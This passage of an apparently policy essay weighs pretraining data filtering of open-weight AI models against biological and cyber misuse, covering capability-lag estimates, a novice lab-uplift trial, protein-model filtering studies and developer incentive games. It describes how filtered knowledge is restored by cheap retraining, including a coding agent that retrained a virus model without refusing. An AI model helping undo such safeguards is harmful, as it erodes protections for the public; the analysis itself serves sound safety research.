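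The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made similar estimates for hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the lag at 4 to 7 months for recent models, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The table shows these estimates alongside those from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

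| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including hacking and science | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, software, science and mathematics | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | UK AISI |
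| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |

Whether filtering a new open-weight model is worthwhile depends on how it compares with other open models. The lag between open and closed models gives only an upper limit on the new model's lead over other open ones. If a developer published the weights of a model as good as the best closed one, that model would be several months ahead of anything else a misuser could download. A typical new open-weight model has a much smaller lead, or none.

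### Hacking

Most official testing of open-weight models concerns hacking, partly because a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network has worked. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), last updated in August, covers Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July. The two institutes gave K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best US models.

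K3 was much further behind the best closed models on the most difficult work. In 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it never ran code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

By the summer of 2026, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model that could, at least occasionally, attack a small, poorly defended network without help. Removing hacking knowledge from a similar model therefore protects few people from that kind of attack. However, the simulated network had no defenders and raised no alarms.

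This evidence about hacking can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, which could be shorter or longer. UK AISI says its results support no conclusions about other capabilities. A model can get better at hacking by practising on tasks that a computer marks, whereas laboratory work is slow and physical.

### Biology in the 2026 models

The official assessments include general science tests, on which the open models are close behind. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI recorded 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On another test, made up of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the three leading US models scored between 79% and 83%. The gap was far wider on CAISI's hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%.

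The average lag across several subjects therefore probably overstates how far open models trail in written science. But a test can no longer distinguish models well when most of them score above 90%, and knowing graduate-level science is not the same as knowing how to make a weapon.

Other open models also overtook gpt-oss on science scores within months. In tests published in December 2025, CAISI measured 71.2% on GPQA for gpt-oss, 81.3% for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 83.8% for the newer Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI reported 80.1% for gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting, which is still lower than both. Yet a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had fewer than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age. Most of those downloads had nothing to do with misuse, but they are further evidence that people don't simply move to the model with the highest score.

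CAISI has also tested how models respond to sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than US models. The test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, so a model trained on filtered data could do badly by giving confident, detailed and wrong answers. A model with hazardous knowledge could also do well by refusing. CAISI tested the US models with their companies' screening systems switched on, which downloaded models don't have.

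SecureBio's *BioTIER* test has the same limit, because it measures refusals. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that a handful of very capable closed models have the strongest guardrails. It adds that even these guardrails offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are available. This is the same objection as the one to filtering one model, applied to refusals.

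The official assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give no accuracy scores for hazardous biology or laboratory troubleshooting, so the evidence that these models have this knowledge is indirect. Earlier models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests in 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 score higher on general science than DeepSeek R1-0528 did. However, OpenAI did not test a GLM model, and the assessment of Kimi K3 covers only hacking. The newer models are still unlikely to be worse at weapons-relevant biology than the earlier ones, unless their developers deliberately removed that knowledge.

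Test scores cannot settle whether developers filtered their models' training data. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, helped write the framework that ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open weights, but CAISI notes that the company reported no results for the model on safeguard tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that their team at SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering the training data of several frontier models, but they do not name the models. Outsiders who call a rival model unfiltered are often assuming it, and a developer should test the rival before using that assumption to justify skipping its own filter.

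### Whether models help beginners in the laboratory

A person with a model that answers every question correctly may still ruin the experiment. The largest test of this is a randomized trial by Active Site, a research non-profit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

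Participants had to work out for themselves which methods, equipment and materials to use. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants with AI access could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for individual tasks.

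| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where its users succeeded about six days sooner. It helped less with assembling DNA, because the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

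So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. The team afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. Models of that period most likely gave beginners a modest benefit, and a large one is unlikely.

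The trial used only closed models and did not test filtering, but it is still relevant to the claim that the models already available help novices. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, o3, which participants could use, did better than the open-weight models of the time. If the best closed models gave novices only modest help, those open models probably gave no more. This weakens the objection's claim that the available models already offer a lot of dangerous help. It also weakens the case for filtering models of that strength, since the filter would have had little uplift to remove.

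The open models of 2026 are stronger. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which participants received in the last weeks of the trial. The trial may therefore be a rough guide to what V4 Pro could do for a beginner. It may be a poorer guide to GLM-5.2, which is roughly level with GPT-5.2, a model released after the trial ended. Beginners may also have become better at using AI since the trial, in which 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

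Other researchers consider the danger greater. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites controlled studies and benchmarks suggesting that AI helps substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but it calls for larger studies to confirm this. The Active Site trial does not refute either view, because its participants were mostly undergraduates doing paid work in a well-equipped laboratory, and it did not test obtaining materials or setting up the laboratory. The same model might help a trained biologist more, since a biologist can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

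### Specialised biological tools

The models already available also include AI models built for biology, which people use to design proteins or predict how a mutation will change a virus. Most learn from protein structures or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing virology papers from a chatbot's training data has no effect on these models.

Few biological AI models have documented safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general language models, and found documented safeguards on only 3.2%. The share was 95% among leading language models but 1.4% among the rest. Epoch AI used language models to collect most of the data, but its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand. In an earlier count, published in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than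 360 biology models.

A lack of protection matters more for tools that could do serious harm. The US research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked at more than 1,100 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. They rated 13 "red", meaning a high priority for reducing risk, and 15 "amber", meaning each needs its own review. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the red tools can help with tasks such as predicting mutations that let a dangerous virus evade immunity. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that 61.5% of the tools rated most dangerous were fully open source, which is 8 of the 13.

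Only about 23% of all the models in Epoch AI's survey had open weights. The two surveys define openness differently and 13 tools is a small sample, but these figures show no sign that developers keep the riskiest tools more closed than the others.

Epoch AI found that developers had removed dangerous sequences from the training data of 35% of the biology-specific models with safeguards. The filtered models include Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, and the open-weight version of the protein model ESM3. Epoch AI did not test how well the filtering worked and warns that retraining can undo it when the weights are open.

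These tools cannot replace a general model for everyone. A program that proposes a protein does not teach a beginner to keep cells alive, and using it well takes training. General models may reduce that difficulty. Mueller and Donoughe report that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, can already use protein-design tools effectively but are inconsistent over a long series of steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents could lower the expertise needed to use such tools and might also help people restore abilities that developers had filtered out. An agent could lower the expertise needed without knowing much virology, so a general model with carefully filtered training data might still make an unfiltered biological tool easier to use.

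## Whether filtering protects more as models become more capable

Anyone who has downloaded an unfiltered model can keep it, but it won't get better at reasoning or planning without further training. A would-be misuser who wants more help therefore needs a newer model. The insurance argument for filtering starts from this fact. Its supporters can accept that filtering a typical open-weight model protects few people today, because other models are about as good. They are concerned about a future model that is well ahead of other available models. If its developer has filtered the training data, misusers get the new abilities without the hazardous knowledge. To get both in one model, they have to wait until someone releases an unfiltered model of similar strength.

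Filtering is like insurance because the developer has to decide on it early, before pretraining, when nobody knows how capable the model will be or what rivals will have published by the time it is finished. If tests of the finished model give alarming results, the developer can withhold the weights but can't filter the data without training again. The burden is small, since filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the training computation and sacrificed some usefulness in biology.

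### How much time a filter buys

As an illustration, suppose that without filtering, a new open-weight model would score 80 out of 100 for how much it helps with some harmful task. Suppose also that the best unfiltered rival scores 65 and that new versions of it gain 2.5 points a month. The rival will reach 80 in six months. If serious harm becomes possible at a score of 75, the rival will reach that level in four months, so filtering the new model delays serious harm by four months. For the remaining two months, filtering still keeps the highest score among available models below 80, but misusers already have a model capable enough to cause serious harm.

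Let *u* be the new model's unfiltered score, *r* the rival's score on the day of release, *g* the rival's gain per month and *h* the score at which serious harm begins. The delay in months is

(*h* − *r*) / *g*, if *r* < *h* ≤ *u*,

and zero otherwise. The filtered model's own score makes no difference as long as it stays below *h*. The delay can never exceed the new model's lead in months, which is (*u* − *r*) / *g*.

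| Situation | New model unfiltered | Best unfiltered rival | Pool reaches 75 without the filter | Pool reaches 75 with the filter | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | 80 | 65 | At once | After 4 months | 4 months |
| Narrow lead | 80 | 72.5 | At once | After 1 month | 1 month |
| Lead, but below the harmful level | 72 | 65 | After 4 months | After 4 months | None |
| New model trails | 60 | 65 | After 4 months | After 4 months | None |
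| Every leading developer filters | 80 | 65, no longer improving | At once | After 10 months | 10 months |

In the last row, the rival's developer also starts to filter. Its old unfiltered version stays at 65, and the best developer that still doesn't filter has reached only 50 and needs ten months to reach 75 at 2.5 points a month. A leading developer's filter therefore causes a delay of four months if no other leader filters and ten months if the others do. If no developer outside the group ever caught up, the delay would last until someone put the missing knowledge back into a filtered model.

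Nobody knows the score at which serious harm begins, so a developer has to average the delay from filtering over the possible thresholds. If every threshold between 50 and 100 is equally likely, there is a 30% chance that it lies between the rival's 65 and the new model's 80. The average delay in that case is three months, so the expected delay is 0.9 months. If the rival scored 75 instead, the chance would be 10%, the average delay one month and the expected delay 0.1 months. Cutting the lead to a third therefore cuts the expected delay to a ninth. Filtering provides a much longer expected delay when the developer is well ahead of the pool of unfiltered models than when it is slightly ahead, and no delay when it trails the pool.

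A lead of six months would be unusual, because even the best closed models are only about four to eight months ahead of the open ones. Progress also comes in jumps, so a rival may overtake everyone the following week, or only after five months without a release.

### Larger models lose more to a filter

The insurance argument also requires filters to keep working in strong models. Three groups have trained filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes, and each found that the gap between the two on the removed subject widened as the models grew. These results are evidence against the concern that, because larger models learn more from each example, the few hazardous documents that slip past a filter might be enough for them.

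In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models this small learn too little about weapons for a useful test, so the pair removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They measured the effect by how much training computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. These ratios make the effect look larger than it is, because predictions improve slowly as computation grows, but the filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

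In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, filtered models again fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, while their performance on the subjects they kept held steady. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics mostly by learning how English sentences and scientific papers work, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement comes from physics itself, which a filtered model never sees. On this account, the gap widens because larger unfiltered models learn more from the removed documents, not because the filter gets better at finding them.

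The insurance argument depends on this pattern, but the experiments used much smaller models than the ones the argument is about. Leading open-weight models have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they kept virology as the specialist subject in the scaling runs, so those runs did not test the effect of removing it. Both teams mostly measured how well models predict text, which is an indirect measure of how well they can help a person do something.

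The labels may also get worse as models improve. Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they were training to decide which text was medical, and they point out that the developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to do the labelling. A filter has to catch nearly all of the targeted text before it protects more as models grow. When Roland and colleagues left half the training data for an 800-million-parameter model unlabelled, the filter missed many of the documents it was meant to remove, and the model learned about as much of the removed subjects as an unfiltered model given 85% as much training. This fits OpenAI's result with gpt-oss, where halving the biology data had no measurable effect on the model.

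### The protein-model study

The most detailed test of scale in biology concerns specialised tools. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using about 315 billion tokens for each. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and SecureBio. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of models that treat a protein as a text written in amino acids and are trained to fill in amino acids hidden from the sequence.

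Some models were trained on all the data and others on data with some or all viral proteins removed. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Each model was then tested on how well it filled in hidden amino acids, predicted the effects of mutations and identified parts of a protein that touch when it folds.

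The mutation test shows the effect of scale most clearly. It compares a model's ranking of thousands of protein mutations with a ranking based on their effects measured in laboratories. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The filtered models were trained on no viral proteins. The table shows how much the average correlation rose from the smallest models to the largest.

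| Models | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Filtered | 0.071 | 0.231 |

As models grew, filtered models improved about 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins (95% range 13% to 60%) and nearly as much on other proteins. The filter lowered the average viral correlation by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 at 650 million. The drop was not statistically significant at the three smaller sizes, so a developer that tested this filter only on a small model would have wrongly concluded that it did not affect mutation prediction.

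The other tests showed the same pattern. Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. On the folding test, the loss on viral proteins grew from 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters to 2.8 at 3 billion. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed, and the largest filtered models did slightly better on them in the folding test. At 650 million parameters, broader filtering that removed 42 times as many entries made the damage to viral predictions only about 1.6 times as large.

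The effect was uneven across virus families. Among families with enough test sequences to count, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest filtered model's loss in filling in hidden amino acids. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation prediction got worse. The correlation for mutation prediction in retroviruses fell by 0.342 over six experiments, enough to account for more than half of the average drop across all 31 viral experiments. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018 over nine experiments.

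Maiwald and colleagues link this to how well the unfiltered models performed. Those models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering had the most to remove there. This fits the general finding that filtering reduces a model's abilities more when the model would otherwise have learned more, but it makes the headline result a poor guide to any particular virus. ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and a stronger design might lose more on influenza. The study can't show whether it would, because the team used one design and trained each model once. The researchers also acknowledge that their tests don't measure the ability to cause harm.

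### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues also retrained the filtered models on the viral sequences they had withheld, and performance on viral proteins recovered almost completely at every model size. This is the strongest evidence against relying on filters. The most expensive case was restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids, which took about 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common data-centre chip, and would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

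The team makes a similar estimate for language models, putting the computing cost of one of the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50. That run didn't bring the 6.9-billion-parameter model fully up to the level of the unfiltered one, so complete recovery would cost more, but the amount is still trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

Restoring the filtered knowledge takes more computation as models grow. In the protein study, a model with 650 million parameters needed between a sixth and a third of the computation that the 3-billion-parameter model did. Whether larger models also need more data is less clear. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical knowledge from language models and found that the amount of retraining text needed to restore it did not rise with size. The model with 113 million parameters needed 130,000 tokens, and the one with 1 billion needed 100,000.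 In the protein study, larger models did need more tokens, because they had a larger gap to close.

These results allow a rough guess at the cost for a model 100 times the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, though nobody has measured it. Such a model would have 690 billion parameters, close to the size of today's leading open-weight models. If the amount of text stayed the same, the cost would grow in proportion to model size, from $50 to $5,000. If the text needed grew in proportion as well, the cost would be $500,000. A lone amateur might be unable to pay that, but a government or a well-funded group could.

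These prices cover only computing, not finding and preparing the right data. That is easy for proteins, because most sequences are public, but good text on hazardous laboratory knowledge may be scarcer. The work also takes some skill in training models, though coding agents are reducing how much. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports an experiment with Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, had the coding agent Claude Code retrain the model on viruses that infect humans. This took one weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused.

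The recovery was only partial. The retrained model clearly improved on the viruses it had seen, but its gain on a small set of other viruses was not statistically significant. Lukosiute could also use training code that other scientists had published. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model adds little danger, because better public models already exist. They worry that the same weekend's work would be enough to undo a similar filter on a much stronger biological model.

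In the worked example, the four-month delay ends early if someone restores the knowledge in the filtered model before the rival reaches 75. A single capable person could do this and publish the result for everyone. Filtering still stops people who can't retrain a model themselves and don't find a copy that someone else has retrained, but on this evidence it is hard to argue that it delays skilled and determined groups by several months.

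Better methods may make it slower to restore filtered knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text, then used some of it at regular intervals during pretraining to adjust the weights so that the model predicted that text worse. At 113 million parameters, undoing this took three times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone, and at 1 billion it took 20 times as much, with little harm to general ability. The trend is encouraging, but the larger amount is still only about 2 million tokens, or some 20 books. On medical questions, as opposed to medical prose, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the retraining.

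### When a strong model can do without the knowledge

Retraining may not be necessary if the filtered model is capable enough. In the example, filtering causes a four-month delay only if the filtered model scores below 75. A weak model without virology knowledge might score 35, but a very strong one might reach 75 by finding the missing facts or working them out, in which case filtering would cause no delay.

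Looking up the missing knowledge is easier. Filtered models can still use text they are given, and Tse and colleagues warn that search and other tools can supply dangerous text. An old unfiltered model is another possible source. It may know a subject well but reason badly, so a user could pass its information to a new filtered model that reasons well but lacks that knowledge. None of the scaling studies tested such a pair. How well it would work depends on how accurate the old model is and whether the user knows what to ask it.

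A model might also infer hazardous knowledge from harmless text. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which language models pieced together general facts from scattered hints in their training data, and they list the effect of scale on this ability as an open question. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works increasingly well as models grow until, past some size, models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. They recommend testing this with models above 7 billion parameters. They also argue that a model that must work out a dangerous answer step by step gives monitoring systems more to detect. This helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without monitoring.

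The protein study has evidence on both sides. Its authors gave the 3-billion-parameter filtered model extra training on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its viral correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral experiments, the same training closed only 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so filtering still left a clear disadvantage. But when the team filtered out only some viral families, the damage stayed mostly within those families, which suggests that the models needed data on each family and could not work it out from its relatives. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) similarly reports that biological models still do poorly on viral mutations and on cases unlike their training data. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works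 on nuclear and biological security.)

Today's biological models seem unable to reconstruct most of what a filter removes. Large language models differ because they can reason in words and use tools. The scaling experiments were too small to test the effect of those abilities, so the insurance argument is most uncertain for the models it is meant for.

### What could be done with a few months

A four-month delay can reduce risk even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If the risk of an attack is roughly constant while a dangerous model is available, the delay removes four months of that risk. It helps more when a defence is due on a fixed date, because it then shortens the period in which people are exposed.

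In DNA synthesis screening, for example, companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare the sequences they request with those of dangerous organisms, which helps even if the buyer's instructions came from an AI model. The White House issued a stricter national policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy came 15 months after the deadline in the relevant executive order and takes full effect in October 2027. If a developer released the model from the earlier example unfiltered in December 2026, the dangerous period before the policy takes full effect would last about ten months. If the developer filtered the model, that period would start in April 2027 and last about six months.

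This overstates the benefit, because the danger won't end in October 2027. The policy applies to buyers with federal research funding, but not to private laboratories or individuals. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering all suppliers, with binding rules within a year of enactment. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects American market rules to spread screening further. Screening technology also has to improve, since the analysts cited in NTI's horizon scan doubt that comparing sequences with known threats will catch new ones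 designed by AI.

Measured against these timetables, four months is short. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a way to estimate the chance that a defence arrives in time. His model concerns developers that give selected defenders early access before a public release, but the reasoning carries over to filtering. Let *S* be the average wait until misusers find a substitute and *P* the average time defenders need to put protection in place. If both times are random, with a constant chance of ending at any moment, and no release date cuts the period short, the chance that protection comes first is

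*S* / (*S* + *P*).

If a substitute takes four months to appear on average, a defence that takes one month has an 80% chance of being ready first. The chance falls to 27% for a defence that takes 11 months, about as long as the phase-in of the American policy, and to 10% for one that takes three years. These figures overstate how often slow defences would come first, because the model assumes every project has some chance of finishing early, and laws rarely do. A single filtered release can provide enough time for a supplier to update its screening software or for a government to warn laboratories, but not for a new law.

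Vaccines are also slow to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and nobody can design a vaccine in advance for an unidentified pathogen. A delay leaves time for general preparation instead. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. A few extra months help only if this work is already under way.

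Filtering can also slow defenders, such as vaccine researchers who would want a strong model that knows virology. Commey points out that withholding a capability can delay defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is aimed at, although it may still be worthwhile if it reduces other misuse enough. A developer can avoid this conflict by giving defenders a separate version. Roland and colleagues designed a training method for this purpose, which stores each sensitive subject in its own removable part of the network. The developer could publish the weights without the virology part and let approved researchers use the complete model on its own servers. Training all the versions this way cost a fifth as much as training five separate filtered models. But someone could steal the complete model's weights, which would end the delay for attackers.

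## Why developers have little reason to filter alone

A developer that filters its training data bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The size of that benefit depends on what other developers publish. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons not to filter, even if its managers think the danger is real and filtering would help the public.

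### Weakest links and lone releases

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low, round island whose citizens each own a wedge of land. Each decides how high to build the sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so anyone who builds higher than that wastes effort. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good. Clean air is different, because each factory that cuts its smoke improves the air a little, whatever the other factories do.

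Open-weight models are like the sea wall to the extent that misusers can switch between them. If four of five equally capable models know no virology, a misuser can download the fifth. The comparison doesn't hold for weak models, because an unfiltered model that understands little biology adds hardly any danger. The low point in the wall is the unfiltered model that would help a misuser most, which may not come from the developer with the worst filter.

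Unlike Hirshleifer's islanders, who agree that floods are bad, AI developers disagree about how dangerous their models are. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed such disagreement in a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. If each person relies on their own judgement, the action goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic person approves, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value. The group therefore acts too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

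Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model unfiltered would be a mistake, and that each of five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. With ten developers it is 89%. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, which tends to lead them to the same mistakes, so the true chance would be lower.

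The unilateralist's curse fits open release well because a single developer can make the decision for everyone and can't reverse it. The curse can arise without greed or carelessness. A weakest-link problem differs in that it can arise even when everyone judges the danger correctly.

### A game with five developers

A simple game shows how the incentives depend on who suffers the harm. Five developers are about to publish equally capable models, and each loses 5 by filtering. If even one doesn't filter, misusers use its model and cause harm of 100. If all five filter, there is no harm. The numbers are illustrative. The table shows what one developer loses in two versions of the game.

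| Harm each developer bears | What this developer does | Its loss if the other four filter | Its loss if any of the others doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Filters | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | Doesn't filter | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Filters | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | Doesn't filter | 2 | 2 |

When each developer bears 20, the five of them bear all the harm. A developer is then better off filtering if the other four do, because it loses 5 instead of 20. If any of them doesn't, it is better off not filtering, because it would pay for the filter and suffer the harm anyway. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate only if the others do. Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest-link goods because nobody can leave the work to others when the protection fails unless everyone contributes.

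Each developer still needs to be fairly confident that the others will filter. Filtering costs a developer 5 and saves it 20 if the other four all filter, but nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that all four filter is above 25%. If the four decide independently and are equally likely to filter, each has to be at least 71% likely to do so. If ten developers share the same total harm, each bears 10, and the chance that all nine others filter has to be above 50%. Each of the nine then has to be about 93% likely to filter.

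Developers struggle to build that trust because they keep their training data secret. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly afford to filter, but "who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright concerns. A developer can test a rival's model for hazardous knowledge once it is published, but by then the developer has usually finished training its own.

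In the second version of the game, each developer bears only 2 of the harm and outsiders bear the other 90. Each developer is now better off not filtering, whatever the others do. An agreement among the developers can't solve the problem, because it would leave them all worse off. Filtering would cost them 25 in total and save them only 10. For the world as a whole, that 25 would prevent harm of 100. Developers will therefore filter only if someone outside the group, such as a legislature or a large customer, changes what they stand to gain or lose.

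The second version is probably closer to the truth for biological weapons. A pandemic would mostly kill people who have no connection with AI companies, so five developers together would bear far less than a tenth of the harm.

Blame could give developers a stronger incentive to filter, because it falls mainly on the developer whose model the attacker used. Suppose that blame costs this developer another 30, through lawsuits and lost business, and that an attacker is equally likely to use any of the five unfiltered models. A developer that doesn't filter then expects to lose 8, with 2 coming from its share of the harm and 6 from the one-in-five chance of losing 30. If it filters, it loses only 7, so it will filter even though the attacker uses another model and the harm stays at 100. Each remaining developer then has a one-in-four chance of taking the blame, which gives it more reason to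 filter. In principle, this could continue until all five filter.

However, investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, particularly if the attacker ran it privately. If they find out only half the time, the expected blame falls from 6 to 3, and the first developer no longer gains by filtering.

### When one filter prevents some of the harm

The game exaggerates how little a single filter does. Some misusers don't switch models, and a developer may be well ahead of its rivals for a while. Let *a* be the harm that one developer's filter prevents, given what the others are doing. Let *c* be the cost of the filter and *s* the share of the world's harm that the developer bears. The world gains from the filter if *a* > *c*, but the developer gains only if

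*s* × *a* > *c*.

The next table keeps the cost at 5 and varies how much harm the filter prevents.

| Harm prevented by one filter | Net gain to the world | Net gain to a developer that bears 20% of harm | Net gain to a developer that bears 2% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 20 | 15 | −1 | −4.6 |
| 30 | 25 | 1 | −4.4 |
| 100 | 95 | 15 | −3 |

Suppose that each of the five developers bears 20% of the harm, and that each filter reduces the harm by 20, whatever the other developers do. Filtering then saves a developer 4 in harm but takes 5 to do, so none filters and each loses 20. If all five filtered, each would lose only 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each developer does better by not filtering but all would do better if all filtered. An agreement among the developers to filter would help if they could detect cheating.

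A developer whose model is far enough ahead that its filter prevents 30 units of harm would filter without any agreement. But a developer that bears 2% of the harm would need its filter to prevent more than 250 units, which exceeds the total. In the two middle rows of the table, one filter meaningfully reduces harm, yet a developer with little at stake still has no selfish reason to filter. So a company's decision not to filter is poor evidence that filtering alone is useless.

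### What filtering costs a developer

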